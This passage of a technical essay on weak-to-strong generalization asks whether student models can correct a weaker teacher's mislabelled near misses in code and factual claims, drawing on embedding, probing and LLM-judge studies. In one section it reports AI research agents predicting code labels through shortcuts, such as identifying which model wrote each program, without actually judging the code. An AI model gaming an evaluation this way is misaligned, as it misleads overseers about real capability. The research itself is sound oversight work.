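These datasets don't measure how often a randomly chosen change makes a claim false, because the researchers selected or designed most of the edits for their effect on the label. Aarnes and Setty did not try to turn false claims into true ones, because a claim may be false for several reasons and changing one number may not be enough to make it true.

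### Facts that similar facts don't reveal

A reliably labelled neighbour helps a student only if it provides evidence about the mislabelled claim. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example of facts without such evidence. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out another person's, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one.

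They call such facts arbitrary, meaning that the correct answer to each question is drawn at random from a set of possible answers. Every answer in the set is equally likely, and each draw is independent of the answers to all other questions.

Suppose a teacher wrongly labels the claim "Anna's birthday is 3 July" correct. "Ben's birthday is 3 July" differs only in the name, but Ben's birthday has no bearing on Anna's, so the probability that the claim about Anna is true remains 1 in 365. Other claims about Anna provide slightly more evidence. If the student learns that 4 July is wrong, the probability of 3 July rises to 1 in 364. If it learns that 9 October is right, it can rule out 3 July, but only because Anna has one birthday, and giving both claims the same label would be a mistake.

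Rewordings of the claim about Anna do share its label, but the teacher will probably make the same mistake on them too.

Kalai and colleagues also consider a classifier that must separate valid answers from errors, on a test with equal numbers of both. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, a true claim about it looks exactly like a false one, and the classifier can only guess. They then prove a lower limit on the errors of a language model that writes answers to such questions itself. With at least 99% probability,

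error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to its more likely answers and how often those answers occur in the training distribution.

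The formula uses facts seen exactly once because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that the sample missed. The model may have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their number can be used to estimate how often it will encounter one it has never seen.

If s is 20% and there are 100 million training examples, the second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would then be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90 percentage points, so the theorem gives no useful lower limit on the error rate.

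A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but it will then be poorly calibrated. The theorem therefore describes models straight after pretraining and doesn't show that errors are unavoidable in finished models. A student that must label every claim correct or incorrect can't answer "I don't know".

Arbitrary facts can still be well known. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later *Nature* version of the work, that models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries because capitals appear repeatedly in the training data. A student could use such memorised knowledge to correct its teacher, as Burns and colleagues suggested, but the correction would not rely on similar claims.

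*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as the results of calculations. Someone who has learned to add from some examples can work out new sums, and so can detect when one is labelled incorrectly.

### Facts that constrain one another

Many dates and numbers are partly arbitrary and partly constrained by other facts. Nobody could guess the day of Lovelace's death from other people's deaths. But she was born on 10 December 1815 and died at 36, so she must have died between 10 December 1851 and 9 December 1852, which rules out 1853.

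Suppose a teacher wrongly labels "Ada Lovelace died in 1853" as correct, but rightly accepts her birth date and her age at death. A student that can do the subtraction has evidence that at least one of the three labels is wrong. To work out which one, it also needs further facts, such as the date of the funeral, or a reason to trust the teacher more about births and ages than about deaths.

Other constraints are looser. Somebody who wrote a letter in 1843 must have been born before then, which rules out many birth years but doesn't determine the right one. Some facts only make others more likely. If most members of an orchestra live in the same city, where one member lives is evidence of where the others live. A student that relied on this pattern would correct many mistaken addresses but get the address wrong for a member who commutes from elsewhere.

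"Ada Lovelace died in 1852" differs from the mistaken claim by one digit and has the opposite label. "Ada Lovelace died at the age of 36" can help correct the mistake, but it differs in its relation as well as its number, and it bears on the year only when the student combines it with the birth date. A neighbourhood measured in edits would therefore include the contradictory claim long before the useful ones. The useful claims also need reliable labels, and a teacher working from a biography with the wrong year of death may well accept "died at the age of 37" too.

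## Whether models' internal representations separate near misses

Pretraining might place two answers that differ by one edit far apart in a model's internal representation, as RoBERTa's good results on sensitive tasks suggest. Such a representation is a list of numbers, or vector, and a neighbourhood as Lang and colleagues define it can be a ball around an example's vector:

N(x) = {x′ : ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ r}

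Here φ(x) is the vector for x, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ is the straight-line distance between the vectors for x and x′, and r is the radius. Researchers more often report cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. If all vectors have length 1, both measures rank neighbours by closeness in the same order.

### A test with three versions of an answer

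Take a correct answer x, a rewrite x⁺ that is still correct, and a near miss x⁻. For `sum_first`, the rewrite could rename `total`, and the near miss could change `range(n)` to `range(n-1)`. A ball around x can include the rewrite and leave out the near miss only if

‖φ(x) − φ(x⁺)‖ < ‖φ(x) − φ(x⁻)‖

The share of triples that satisfy this inequality is an upper limit on the share that any radius can separate. If 60% satisfy it, then at any radius the ball excludes the rewrite or includes the near miss in at least 40% of triples. If distance were unrelated to correctness, about half of the triples would satisfy the inequality.

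Even a high share of passing triples may not be enough. The ball has the same radius everywhere, and a radius that suits one answer may be too large for another. Each answer also has many near misses. If 90% of triples pass, every answer has ten near misses, and the results are independent, then only about 35% of answers have all ten near misses further away than the rewrite. For the other 65%, a ball large enough to include the rewrite also includes at least one near miss, so all of these answers count towards Wei and colleagues' failure rate μ, although η-robustness is more lenient.

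Building the triples takes care because a supposedly harmless rewrite may break the program. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports a manual check of 39 published code transformations meant to leave behaviour unchanged, of which only 16 showed no errors.

### Sentences with a changed word

Text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a whole passage, respond strongly to wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, used nine embedding configurations to compare each of 20 texts with a version that reversed its meaning and a faithful restatement. The reversal was closer to the original in all 180 cases. The restatement moved the vector between 2.6 and 10.3 times as far as the reversal did.

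This result depends on how people write, because a reversal usually keeps most of the original words, whereas a restatement replaces them. Frias's reversals scored about 0.72 for word overlap with the originals and the restatements about 0.06, on a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical vocabulary). When Frias compared versions with similar overlap, the reversal moved the vector further than the restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

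Frias also compared reversals with light paraphrases that kept as many of the original words as the reversals did. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase is closer to its original than a randomly chosen reversal is to its own. Chance is 0.5, and the two best models scored between 0.79 and 0.90. A small ball around a sentence could therefore include light paraphrases and leave out many reversals.

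A teacher that misjudged a sentence will probably misjudge a light paraphrase of it too, so correcting the error requires neighbours that are worded more differently. But a radius large enough to include full restatements will usually include sentences that reverse the meaning first. The best cut-off also differed between closely and loosely worded versions, by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity, so no single radius suited both.

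Frias tested a tool that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction has kept its meaning. Changed quantities were harder to tell from faithful rewrites than negations were. On two sets of examples, an instruction with a changed quantity was further from the original than a faithful rewrite was in only 16% and 7% of comparisons, compared with 43% and 44% for negations. The tool approved all 56 altered instructions, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. The two sets contain only 15 faithful rewrites between them, and the figures come from one embedding model. They also don't cover dates, so they are only a rough guide to how well embeddings would separate a change from 1852 to 1853.

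Similar names are also hard to separate. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) used 50 people with different surnames whose first names were all variations of John. The similarity scores for entries about different people overlapped heavily with those for matching entries.

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) suggests that embeddings place sentences with opposite meanings close together because the usual notion of semantic similarity is mainly about topic. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the colour of a horse. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "not" into a long sentence about research grants left the cosine similarity at 0.98, while a two-word difference that didn't reverse the meaning gave 0.96. Training can make embeddings more sensitive to such details,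 but *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that it also makes the model worse at finding relevant texts in unfamiliar material.

### Programs with a single bug

Rewriting a program without changing what it does can move its embedding by very different amounts. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 14 embedding models, using 4,500 rewritten programs in C++, Java and Python that still passed all their tests. The table gives the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) for four of the models.

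| Model | Small change to loops or branches | Small change to names or layout | Large insertion of code that has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-Code-3 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.087 |
| CodeR | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.221 |
| UniXcoder | 0.035 | 0.066 | 0.453 |

For each of these models, the largest distance is 8 to 16 times the smallest. A ball that includes all the harmless rewrites must therefore be large compared with the effect of a small edit. Sun and colleagues didn't test bugs, so their figures give only the left side of the inequality.

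Danilov, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), in *Cluster Purge Loss*, report average distances between Java programs and their mutants in a version of UniXcoder trained to recognise which mutants were equivalent to the original. Mutants that behaved differently were on average 0.105 from the original program, and equivalent mutants were 0.111 away. The equivalent mutants should have been closer but were slightly farther away, although the difference is tiny compared with the variation within each group. The averages don't show how many individual triples would pass.

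Kapoor and Khan (2026), in *ExecRetrieval*, measured distance from the request instead. They wrote descriptions of 939 Python functions and paired almost every one with a working program and four versions, each with one bug. Across 23 embedding configurations, a buggy version was at least as close to the description as the working program in 44.3% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. The rate was between 39% and 48% for every type of bug. Putting two to four bugs in one function made almost no difference. This method uses the request and answer together, but it isn't quite the triple test, because two programs can be equally close to a description without being close to each other.

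The best model ranked the working program first for 99.3% of the descriptions when Kapoor and Khan removed the buggy versions of that program from the collection. The figure fell to 67.8% with one buggy version present and to 33.1% with all of them. Random choice among five versions would give 20%.

Both studies tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Sun and colleagues took programs that solved competition problems and used the model to find the ten most similar programs in other languages. The ten included a solution to the same problem 99.1% of the time. In Kapoor and Khan's test, the model ranked the working program first 97.6% of the time without near misses, and 21.4% of the time with them. Its vectors group programs very well by intended task but barely separate working programs from broken ones. A neighbourhood based on them would therefore include solutions written in another style or language,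 but also broken programs.

### Why the choice of distance decides the result

Two vectors can be close together and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a model represents each program by two numbers, the first for style and the second for correctness. The original is at (0, 1), a rewrite in another style is at (5, 1), and a near miss is at (0, −1). The rewrite is 5 away from the original and the near miss is only 2 away, so the triple fails a test that requires the rewrite to be closer. But a rule that uses only the sign of the second number labels all three programs correctly.

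Such a rule is a linear classifier. It computes a score w·φ(x) + b, where w is a direction in the vector space and b is a constant, and uses the sign of the score as the label. Every difference between two programs' vectors adds to the straight-line distance between them, but only differences along w change the score. In practice, the vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so one direction can clearly separate correct programs from incorrect ones and still contribute very little to the distance between them.

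One can build the same preference into the distance by giving extra weight to w:

d(x, x′)² = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² + k(w·φ(x) − w·φ(x′))²

In the example, w is (0, 1). With k = 8, the near miss is 6 away and the rewrite is still 5 away, so the triple passes, although the vectors haven't changed.

In Danilov and colleagues' study, the model's vectors didn't separate the two kinds of mutant by distance, but a small classifier using those vectors identified equivalent mutants with an F1 score of 87%. The researchers then added a training penalty that pushed the two kinds apart. The average distance from the original code became 0.398 for mutants that behaved differently and 0.189 for equivalent ones. Although the distances changed greatly, the F1 score rose only to 89%.

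Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, also used training to change distances. They studied pairs of similar-looking programs that do different things, usually because of changes larger than a single wrong token. An off-the-shelf model rated almost all of these pairs as similar, so its F1 score was 0.03. After training on labelled examples, it scored 0.56 and still recognised rewrites with the same function.

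A failed triple test therefore shows only that the theorems can't be applied with a ball based on that distance. A student may still be able to tell an answer from its near miss.

### Probes for truth and for correct code

Researchers look for directions like w with linear probes. They run a language model on labelled examples, record its hidden states (the vectors it computes at each layer), and fit a linear classifier to them. One simple choice for w is the average vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) credits this method to Marks and Tegmark, whose paper *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that directions learned from one set of statements also worked on other topics and sentence structures.

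The false statements can be near misses. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, illustrate the method with a question about the capital of France, answered once with "Paris" and once with "Marseille". A probe that tells these answers apart has detected a difference that might be barely visible in an embedding organised by topic. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probes were most accurate in the middle layers, and linear probes did better than a small neural network.

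Later work has found limits to how far truth directions generalise. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, although two directions together can handle both. Probes trained on a single task also fail on other tasks, but training on more than 40 varied datasets helps. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that the directions for different tasks are at right angles, so knowing one would not help find another.

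For code, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues fitted probes to four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each probe had to choose the correct program from a set of four, in which the other three were failed attempts by other language models. When the training examples came from the same benchmark as the test, the probes chose correctly between 41% and 61% of the time, more often than the models' own output probabilities or stated confidence did. When the training examples came from elsewhere, accuracy was usually lower, and one probe scored 12%, well below the 25% expected by chance.

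Because failed attempts differ from correct programs in many ways besides the mistake, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, trained probes on pairs of programs that differed only by a single fault, such as `a + b` changed to `a - b`. On new pairs of the same kind, the probes were 83.3% accurate for BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use software libraries, and 71.6% accurate for HumanEval. The hidden states of even fairly small models can therefore separate working programs from near misses.

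The same probes did badly on the original task of choosing among four independent attempts. On BigCodeBench they were right 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for probes trained on independent attempts. On HumanEval the drop was smaller, from 52.8% to 47.6%. Choosing the wrong layer caused part of the BigCodeBench failure, but accuracy at the best layer was still only 36.8%.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that recognising an altered copy of a program and judging an independent attempt are different abilities. The probe may also have scored highly partly because it learned what altered code looks like, since the correct program in each pair was always the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect one was always a machine-made alteration of it. The scores barely changed when the researchers had a language model rewrite some of the faulty programs while keeping the fault,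 but they didn't rewrite the correct ones.

### If the representation already contains the answer

If distance depended only on a direction that perfectly separated correct answers from incorrect ones, every correct answer would be a neighbour of every other correct answer and of no incorrect one. Labels would never flip within a neighbourhood, and each neighbourhood would reach as far as possible. For a teacher that mislabels 10% of each class, Wei and colleagues' bound would then limit the student's error to about 2.2%.

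But a representation that separates near misses from correct answers already contains the answer. The argument about neighbours then looks circular, because it assumes the separation it is meant to explain. The same objection can be raised against the experiments. Danilov, Li, Ribeiro and their colleagues all used true labels to find a direction or to reshape the distances, and anyone who had such labels for near misses could train the student on them directly. The objection is weaker for neighbourhoods built without a learned metric, such as those based on running the programs.

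In Burns and colleagues' account of weak-to-strong generalization, weak labels are meant to draw out knowledge that the student already has, so it is no objection that the student has it. The student still needs labels because its vectors also reflect topic, length, style and much else, and it has to learn which of these differences the task is about. Labels can contain many mistakes and still be good enough for this purpose.

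A probe can use a representation that separates near misses without reliable labels for them. One common method finds the line along which pairs of correct and incorrect programs differ most, but not which end of the line means "correct". Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues identify that end by a majority vote among labelled examples. If a teacher were right 70% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to one another, about a hundred of its labels would almost certainly be enough for this vote. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* describes some early truth probes that separated true statements from false ones without any true labels.

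The reply works only if the student already has the knowledge. Weak labels can't draw out a birthday the student never encountered, or the effect of a bug it can't work out.

The reply can also fail when the student has the knowledge, because the teacher's labels may fit a different direction better. Suppose 45% of answers are correct, 45% are badly wrong and 10% are near misses. The teacher judges the first two groups perfectly but accepts 80% of the near misses. The student's vectors have one direction for correctness and another for plausibility, and the plausibility direction groups near misses with correct answers. A student that uses correctness disagrees with the teacher on 8% of the data, while one that uses plausibility disagrees on only 2%. Training therefore favours plausibility, and the student accepts every near miss, including those the teacher rejected.

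In this example, correctness fits the teacher's labels better than whatever the teacher mistakes for it only if the teacher catches more than half of the near misses. Greater capability doesn't remove the problem, since a more capable student is likely to represent both. It might even combine the two directions and reproduce the teacher's labels more exactly.

People could test for this by running the triple test, or fitting a probe, on easy examples that they can label reliably. A few hundred triples would be enough to estimate the pass rate on those examples to within several percentage points. But the result would apply to harder work only if the same direction or distance carried over, and the probes trained on single faults in BigCodeBench didn't carry over even to other attempts at the same tasks.

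## Which mistakes teachers make on near misses, and which of them students correct

A student can use neighbouring examples to correct its teacher's mistakes only if those mistakes are scattered, so that a mislabelled answer is close to correctly labelled answers of the same class. How much the student can correct therefore depends on which details the teacher misses and how consistently it misses them.

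### A teacher that always overlooks the detail

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 answers, of which 500 are correct, 200 are badly wrong and 300 are near misses. It labels the correct and the badly wrong answers accurately but accepts every near miss, because it can't detect the details that make them wrong. The teacher labels 70% of the answers accurately but mislabels 60% of the incorrect ones.

The theorem by Lang and colleagues assumes an error rate below one-half in each class, so it doesn't cover this teacher. Even an ideal neighbourhood, one that linked all the incorrect answers to each other and to no correct answer, would make the student less accurate than the teacher on these answers. The teacher labelled 300 of the 500 "correct", so a student that had to give them all the same label would agree with the teacher most often by choosing "correct", and would lose the teacher's 200 accurate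 labels.

If only 200 of the 500 incorrect answers are near misses, the teacher's error rate in that class falls to 40%, and the ideal neighbourhood would produce the right labels. A more realistic neighbourhood may not, because the closest incorrect programs to a function with `range(n-1)` are copies of it with different variable names or spacing, and the teacher accepts those too. If no near miss has a neighbour that the teacher rejected, the expansion constant c is zero. The bound on the student's error is then D + α, where D is the student's disagreement with the teacher and α is the teacher's error rate, so the bound can't be lower than the teacher's error rate.

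This teacher gives a working function and its near miss the same label, even when the same other change is made to both, so its labels contain no evidence that the two differ, however many programs it labels. Nearby programs that it rejects for another mistake don't help, because they are as close to the working function as to the near miss.

Now suppose a teacher also mislabels 30% of the answers, but its mistakes depend on incidental features such as layout or wording. Each near miss appears in eleven rewritten versions, and the teacher's mistakes on them are independent. A student that gives all eleven versions the same label will follow the majority, which is right for about 92% of the near misses, or about 98% if there are 25 versions of each. The teacher that always overlooks the detail mislabels every version of a near miss, so the majority is always wrong.

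A student can correct scattered mistakes only if the teacher labels most versions of a near miss correctly. If the teacher wrongly accepts 60% of the versions of each near miss, the majority label among eleven versions is right only about 25% of the time, compared with 40% for the teacher's individual labels. Making the student consistent would then increase errors.

### How often judges miss subtle errors

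Some models miss details most of the time. If Aarnes and Setty's Qwen3-8B, trained only on unaltered claims, were the teacher, its error rate on claims made false by a changed number would be far above the one-half limit. GPT-5.4 Pro caught most substituted numbers when it had the evidence, so its error rate would be well below the limit.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether five language models could tell if a program matched its description. The models often rejected correct programs, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. When one model had to explain its judgement, it accepted none of the buggy programs from HumanEval and MBPP, but it also rejected more correct ones. Several models accepted buggy programs more often when the programs came from QuixBugs, a collection of classic algorithms, each with a bug on one line.

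A low rate of accepting buggy programs therefore doesn't show that a judge can detect the details that decide correctness. A judge that rejects nearly everything will also reject near misses, and most of its mistakes will be on correct programs. A student would then need help with working programs, whose neighbours mostly have the opposite label.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 37% of the judges' wrong acceptances to bugs they missed. In one kind of case, the judge missed that the program lacked a check for missing values that the description explicitly required. The 37% is a share of wrong acceptances, so it doesn't show how many bugs the judges caught. The judges were also more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people, which matters if the teacher has to label a model's answers.

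*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that model judges were most reliable on explicit errors that were easy to check from the text alone, such as an unwanted web address. Overall, the judges reported more errors than human experts. Studies like these usually treat human labels or test results as correct, so they can't measure how often people miss the same details.

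Many mistakes also come from a particular misunderstanding. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* categorised cases where models misjudged whether a single change to a program altered its behaviour. In 37 cases, the models misunderstood a rule of the programming language, mainly how the operators `++` and `--` change a variable as a side effect. In another 32, they ignored a restriction that an earlier line had placed on a variable. A teacher with either weakness is likely to repeat the mistake wherever the same construction occurs.

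### Whether a judge repeats its mistake on an equivalent answer

A student can benefit when its teacher gives different labels to versions of a program that do the same thing, because the teacher may label some versions correctly even if it mislabels others. Researchers usually count this inconsistency against a model.

Models often succeed on one version of a program and fail on an equivalent one. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on writing formal specifications, which are exact descriptions of a program's behaviour that software can check. When a model had succeeded on the original program, it failed on between 27.2% and 39.2% of the equivalent versions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing most often. These figures leave out cases where a model failed on the original but succeeded on an equivalent version, which are the cases correction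 needs.

In *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (2025), models compared programs with rewritten versions and failed to recognise 41% of the equivalent ones, or 29% when given some added context. When the test also included edits that changed the program's behaviour, the overall error rates were 24% without the context and 18% with it. The models therefore seem to have been better at detecting those edits than at recognising equivalent versions. But they saw both versions side by side, while a teacher usually sees only one answer.

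Other mistakes persist. In an example from *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), a Mistral model wrongly judged that two programs behaved differently, although it had correctly identified the algorithm in each. It made the same mistake after the researchers rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour. When an edit changed a program's behaviour, the model overlooked the effect.

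Models also tend to accept their own mistakes. *Coding Triangle* (2025) had models judge test cases, each of which pairs an input with the output a program should give. QwQ-32B judged up to 90% of the official cases correctly. When models judged cases they had written themselves, they erred mostly by accepting wrong ones. A model that has miscalculated an output may well miscalculate it again when checking.

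Real teachers thus make both scattered and repeated mistakes. Rewriting a program changes many judgements, but a judge that misinterprets an operator or misses a requirement will probably make the same mistake after the variables are renamed. None of these studies includes the most direct test, which would be to take near misses that a judge had accepted, rewrite each one several times without removing its error, and count how often the judge accepted it again. Most of the models tested are also much weaker than current ones, which would make fewer mistakes but might repeat them just as consistently.

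### Gains on language tasks, chess and preferences

The main measure of what students achieve comes from Burns and colleagues, who compared each student with the same model trained on true labels:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the same student model scores 80% when trained on true labels, the student has recovered half of the gap.

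Their 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where students predicted the best move, the smallest teachers produced almost no gain. Students only slightly larger than their teachers could recover over 40%, but larger students recovered less. When students predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, they typically recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

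The weaker chess results fit the idea that sensitive labels are hard to correct, since moving one piece by one square can change the best move. But the language datasets also included sensitive tasks, such as judging whether one statement follows from another. The three settings also differed in how much a student could have learned beforehand. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy only on whole test sets, not separately on near misses.

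They also tested whether models trained on easy chess puzzles, all correctly labelled, could solve hard ones. These models did better on average than models without this training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better, and sometimes slightly worse. Correct labels for obvious cases may therefore not be enough to teach a student the subtle ones.

### Students remove random errors and copy predictable ones

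Another experiment by Burns and colleagues compared different kinds of mistake directly. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of science questions. The teacher could use only some of the numbers in each representation, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly. The student barely improved on the teacher.

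The researchers then replaced the teacher's labels with true labels, flipping some at random to keep the same error rate. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a teacher that used 300 numbers, the student removed those errors but kept the teacher's predictable ones, ending up about as accurate as the teacher's original labels.

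Further tests placed the same number of errors on the longest questions, the shortest questions, or those on which a strong model was least confident. The students' gains varied widely, even though the teachers were equally accurate. When all the errors were on the longest questions, students began copying them sooner than they copied a real teacher's errors. A teacher that accepts every plausible near miss also follows a rule that a capable student could learn.

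Students of real teachers copied some mistakes too. They often agreed with the teacher on more examples than the teacher had labelled correctly, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell during the first pass through the data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* describes a similar pattern in its mathematical model, where a student with plenty of data corrects labels early but can lose the benefit if training continues.

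Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people are the teachers. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones, because they learn from so much human writing.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the distinction exact for a simple kind of student, one that fits the teacher's labels as closely as it can by combining a fixed set of features. Errors here are average squared differences from the truth, and the teacher's error divides into two parts:

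teacher's error = part the student can represent + part it can't

student's error = part the student can represent + A

A is the error the student would still have if it learned from perfect labels. The student therefore improves on the teacher only if the part of the teacher's error that it can't represent is larger than A. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Giving the student more features usually reduces A, but also lets it represent more of the teacher's mistakes.

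*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), which studies a related linear setting, finds that a student can filter out noise in its teacher's labels. But if the teacher can't represent part of the true rule, the student doesn't learn that part either, even if it could have learned it from correct labels. A teacher that can't represent loop boundaries would limit its student in the same way.

Comparing the student with its teacher doesn't show which case applies. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical, but the truth differs. Training on a teacher's labels reduces the error from 11.25 to 8.25 in one situation and raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the other. No method can tell the situations apart without some true labels or other information about the truth.

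A student's disagreement with its teacher does limit how much it can have improved. In the example with 300 accepted near misses, a student that agrees with the teacher on 95% of the 1,000 answers can have corrected at most 50 of them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for models that output probabilities:

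teacher's loss − C√d ≤ student's loss ≤ teacher's loss + C√d

Loss measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones, d measures how far the student's are from the teacher's, and C is a positive constant. Training reduces d, and so reduces both the greatest possible improvement and the greatest possible harm.

Yao and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that when models predict numbers instead of classes, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount the two models disagree. If the student can reproduce the teacher's predictions almost exactly, this guaranteed improvement may be close to zero.

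A test of the classification results used GPT-2 and Pythia models, trained on 4,000 examples for each stage to recognise which of two answers people had judged less harmful. Students did better when their teachers were more capable, which is consistent with the bounds. The data contained no separately scored near misses in code or factual claims.

### Learning the detail from answers with an obvious mistake

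A student might still learn about a detail that its teacher can't detect if the detail often occurs with something the teacher can detect. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) divides the useful information in an example into easy patterns, which both models can learn, and hard patterns, which only the student can learn. The paper defines overlap density as the share of examples that contain both. The teacher labels these examples using the easy pattern, and the student learns from them what the hard pattern means. The student can then label examples that contain only the hard pattern.

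Their theorem adapts one by Lang and colleagues. It requires that the correctly labelled overlapping examples have enough neighbours among the mislabelled examples that contain only the hard pattern, and that the student be robust on the overlapping examples.

In an artificial test, Shin and colleagues used 100 training examples with only the easy pattern and 100 with only the hard one, then added examples with both, five at a time. As they added more, the student improved most on examples with only the hard pattern, where the teacher was guessing. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to scoring near misses separately, but its examples were random points, not programs or claims.

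Whether the teacher is guessing or being misled matters. Suppose all 300 near misses in the earlier example contain an off-by-one error, and so do 100 of the 200 badly wrong programs. The teacher then rejects 100 of the 400 programs with this error, but only because of their other, obvious mistakes. Those obvious mistakes explain all of the teacher's labels, so the student has no reason to treat off-by-one errors as important.

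If the teacher guessed on the near misses instead, it would reject about 150 of them and none of the working programs. The student could then learn that off-by-one errors make rejection more likely. In Shin and colleagues' model, the teacher guesses on examples with only the hard pattern because they contain nothing it can use. Near misses have many features it can use, but almost all of them suggest that the answer is correct.

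To find overlapping examples, Shin and colleagues first identify hard examples by selecting those on which the teacher has low confidence. But a teacher that can't detect the flaw in a near miss may be as confident about it as about a correct answer, so this method would put many near misses in the wrong group.

Shin and colleagues also tested Qwen1.5 0.5B as a teacher and Llama 3 8B as a student on 19 language datasets. Students generally improved as the estimated proportion of overlapping examples rose. They could do worse than the teacher when there were very few such examples, and they approached the accuracy of a student trained on true labels when there were many. These results are for whole test sets, so they don't show which mistakes the students corrected.

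### Results on code

Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* includes one of the few experiments in which a student model learns to judge code from a weaker teacher's labels. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Both judged whether programs correctly solved problems from TACO, a collection of programming tasks. The training problems ranged from easy to medium, while the test also included much harder ones. Half of the programs at every difficulty level were correct.

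On this task and two others, most standard methods recovered only about a fifth of the gap. The researchers then had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 develop better methods using data about which chat answers people preferred. The best method recovered 97% of the gap on that data. On new tasks, it recovered 94% in mathematics but only 47% in code, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

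Even a student that recovers 47% of the gap may not have corrected any near misses. Suppose the teacher labels 600 of 1,000 test programs correctly and a student trained on true labels would get 900 right, a gap of 300. If 150 of the teacher's 400 mistakes are near misses, a student trained on the teacher's labels can recover 47% of the gap by correcting 141 of the other 250. Wen and colleagues don't report a separate score for near misses, so we can't rule this out from their results.

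The agents also found ways to predict the code labels without judging the code. They worked out which programs came from the same language model and which groups contained more correct solutions. In other cases, they wrote tests and ran the programs. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted these shortcuts. In response, they had the agents develop methods on the chat data and used the code and mathematics data only to check whether those methods carried over. A student could likewise learn to associate a certain style with correctness and become more accurate on the collection without recognising more bugs.

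Another recent method improves how a student writes programs instead of how it judges them. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, have the student write programs and reward it when they pass automatic tests. Training on this reward alone would adjust the student's next-word scores in some direction g. The method compares the teacher before and after its own training to find the direction d in which its scores moved, and then strengthens the part of g that lies along d:

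adjusted direction = g + λ × (part of g along d)

In most of their experiments, λ is 0.5 by the end of training. The teacher changes what the adjustment emphasizes, but the tests determine what counts as success. If the tests provide no signal, g is zero and the teacher has no effect.

For code, the teacher was a trained Qwen3-8B-Base and the student was Qwen3-14B-Base. The table gives average scores on four sets of programming problems. For the trained students, the scores are also averages over five points during training.

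| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.15 |
| Student before training | 27.71 |
| Student trained with tests only | 35.76 |
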